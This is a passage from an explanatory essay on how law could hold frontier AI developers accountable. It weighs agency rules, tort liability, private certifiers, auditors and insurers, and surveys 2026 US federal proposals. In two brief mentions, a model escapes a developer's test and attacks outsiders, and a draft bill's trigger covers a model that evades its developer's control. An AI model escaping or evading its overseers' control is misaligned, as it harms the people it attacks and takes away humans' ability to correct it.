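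Even an outdated rule may be better than no rule. Suppose an agency requires the sound process, and researchers then find a method that reduces the risk just as much for $15 million. Until the agency changes its rule, each release costs $25 million more than necessary. But without a rule, a developer worth $1 billion under strict liability would choose the weak process, because that would cost it $20 million in expected damages, while the new method would cost it $25 million in all. The total expected cost to society would then be $200 million, $85 million more than with the new method.

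An agency could reduce the waste by accepting any method that a developer proves is equally safe, but it would need enough funding and expert staff to check the proof.

### The Three Mile Island rule

A legislature can also let an agency decide what counts as careful and a court decide whether the developer owes damages. The litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident is an example of this division.

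About 2,000 people sued the companies that owned, ran or supplied the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, alleging that radiation had injured them. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radiation at the edge of the plant set the standard of care, so a jury could not apply a stricter standard from Pennsylvania's tort law. The plaintiffs also wanted the jury to enforce a separate federal rule that operators keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The court refused because a jury would then decide how safe a nuclear plant had to be, which was the regulator's job.

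Clear standards did not make causation easier to prove. The plaintiffs still had to show that radiation above the limit had escaped and had caused their illnesses. The trial judge excluded much of their expert evidence and dismissed the claims in 1996, and the appeals court later upheld the dismissal of ten test cases.

For AI, this arrangement would make the law more predictable and would protect careful developers from being judged in hindsight by a jury. For example, an agency might forbid developers to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test of its ability to attack industrial control systems. After an attack, a court would ask whether the developer had run the test, what the score was and whether obeying the rule would have prevented the harm.

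The arrangement depends on the quality of the agency's rule. If the limit were too high, a developer could know that its model was dangerous, stay within the limit and owe nothing. A jury can correct that kind of mistake. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which concerned a worker contaminated with plutonium, the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear rules did not prevent a state from imposing punitive damages on a company that had complied with most of those rules. Congress has since changed the law on suits over nuclear accidents.

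The Three Mile Island rule also depended on a number that an instrument could measure. Most frontier safety rules are closer to "as low as reasonably achievable", an instruction that the court would not let a jury apply. Congress could use the arrangement for a few precise requirements, but somebody would still have to interpret a general duty of care.

### Certifiers, auditors and insurers

Private organisations could do some of this work. Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework, proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set standards for developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. A certified developer would owe no tort damages when somebody misused its model, but would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

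Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilisation itself. One could reply as Anthropic did about laptops, since a developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries protected from such lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in America, so a legislature that follows their example needs regulators strong enough to replace the lawsuits.

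Competition between certifiers is supposed to keep costs down and encourage better ways of checking models, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

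Revocation might come too late for the people who most need it. Suppose a certifier approves a weak process, and the developer's model helps a terrorist cause $10 billion of damage. Unless the revocation applied to harm that had already happened, the victims would have no claim against a developer that had been careless but not grossly negligent. The threat of revocation would mainly protect potential victims of later catastrophes.

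Ball suggests changes that would avoid much of this problem. The protection could stop at $500 million of damage, or a certificate could create only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut. A ceiling would be the opposite of Illinois's SB 3444, whose protection began at $1 billion. Ball's full protection also excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models, so outsiders could still sue a company whose model escaped from a test and attacked them.

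California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used a similar idea. The original bill would have let the state attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", whose certificates would help developers defend themselves against suits for injury and property damage. The attorney general's choice of certifiers would therefore have mattered as much as any standard in the statute.

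Who pays the certifier matters too. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee. Inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much each one mattered, but it is still a good reason not to let developers pick their own certifiers.

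An insurer has a stronger reason to judge accurately because it loses money when it misjudges. If it mistook the weak process for the sound one, it would charge $100 million to cover an expected loss of $200 million. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think insurers' influence over their customers' safety is overstated, and that catastrophic AI risks may be too uncertain to insure. Certifiers are more practical for now because they could work without a market for $10 billion policies.

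### Using rules and damages together

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed that companies may take too little care when they are unsure what courts will demand, and that adding a minimum safety standard to liability can correct this. The minimum can sometimes be lower than the one an agency would have to set if there were no liability.

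The running example shows why. Suppose courts have trouble telling good safety processes from bad ones:

| Safety process | Cost | Expected harm | Chance that a court finds fault | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $0 | $200 million | 35% | $70 million |
| Patchy | $10 million | $180 million | 35% | $73 million |
| Sound | $40 million | $100 million | 32% | $72 million |

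With liability alone, the developer chooses the weak process. If an agency adds a ban on only that process, the developer chooses the sound one, because the patchy process would cost it $1 million more than the sound one. If the same ban applied without liability, the developer would choose the patchy process, and the total expected cost would be $190 million instead of $140 million.

The agency has to set a higher minimum for a developer that could not pay the full damages. Under strict liability, a developer worth $3 billion would expect to pay $60 million with the weak process, $64 million with the patchy one and $70 million with the sound one. If the agency forbade only the weak process, this developer would choose the patchy one, so the agency would have to require the sound one.

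Combining agency rules with liability works only if complying with the rules does not automatically protect a developer from lawsuits. Otherwise, a company with an unusually dangerous model would have no reason to go beyond the minimum. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection could also stop safety practices from developing while researchers still understand AI safety poorly. A legislature could instead treat compliance as evidence of care, and give it more weight when the agency had considered the specific danger that caused the harm.

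### Who would judge under the federal proposals of 2026

Federal politicians and companies have proposed very different judges.

| Proposal | Who would judge the developer | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Commerce secretary and government auditors, with federal courts deciding disputes over blocked models | At a standstill in late September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators, the Commerce Department and a federal judge | Anthropic promised revisions in October |
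| Civil society letter | Government as standard-setter, with independent auditors | Sent to Senate leaders in September |
| CLAIM Act | Courts, after harm | Discussion draft released in October |
| White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the companies | Auditors due by 31 December |

The Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government would be able to block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

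The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, but the negotiators were considering giving an official much of the jury's job of judging whether a developer took reasonable care. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to the Reuters story reproduced in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. If the law let the secretary decide, developers could learn the standard before releasing a product, but it might change with each administration.

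By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had also said the government already had adequate powers, which made his signature doubtful. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will expire in early January 2027. Democrats, who will then take control, argue that the speed of AI development demands action (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*).

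#### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In 2024 Anthropic asked California to abandon its proposed agency. In October 2026 it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would give the Commerce Department a large role. Private evaluators would register with the department and examine developers and their models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic called the same deadline too short for developers' own reports of safety incidents.

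According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to halt the model.

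This power is for emergencies. In the running example, the weak process leaves a 2% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. That is a very good reason not to release the model, but a court might well decide that a 2% chance does not make the catastrophe imminent. Preventing ordinary carelessness would then depend on the evaluators' influence and on whatever lawsuits remained possible.

The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would stop a developer from buying a favourable report directly, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of more work, which is the problem that random assignment addressed in Gujarat.

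Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

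Twenty organisations set out the critics' preferred approach in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, along with mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stronger laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter did not mention lawsuits, so it left open whether a developer that met the government's standards could still owe damages.

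Democrats have also supported using both courts and officials. On the day Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act to help victims sue, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Cantwell had said in September that scientists at the national laboratories should test the most powerful models. The laboratories' results could become evidence in a victim's suit, so the two ideas are compatible.

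#### What happens to state lawsuits

Both the Senate proposal and Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws. Their wording could determine whether victims can still sue, because tort law is mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence suits over a device that regulators had approved. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a suit over a drug with a federally approved label, partly because the drug law contained no similar ban.

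If Congress wanted rules and damages to work together, it would have to preserve tort suits expressly. A ban on all additional state "requirements", even if Congress meant only to replace conflicting state safety standards, could leave victims of a badly supervised developer with no claim.

#### The White House accord

The accord that developers signed with President Trump on 29 September needs no new legislation, but it is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before they know what standards to apply.

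The auditors cannot award damages to victims, but courts could use their findings as evidence. If an auditor warned a developer about a weak safeguard and the developer released the model anyway, the warning would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A favourable report would help the defence, though victims could question who chose the auditor, what it examined and whether the developer gave the auditor everything it needed.
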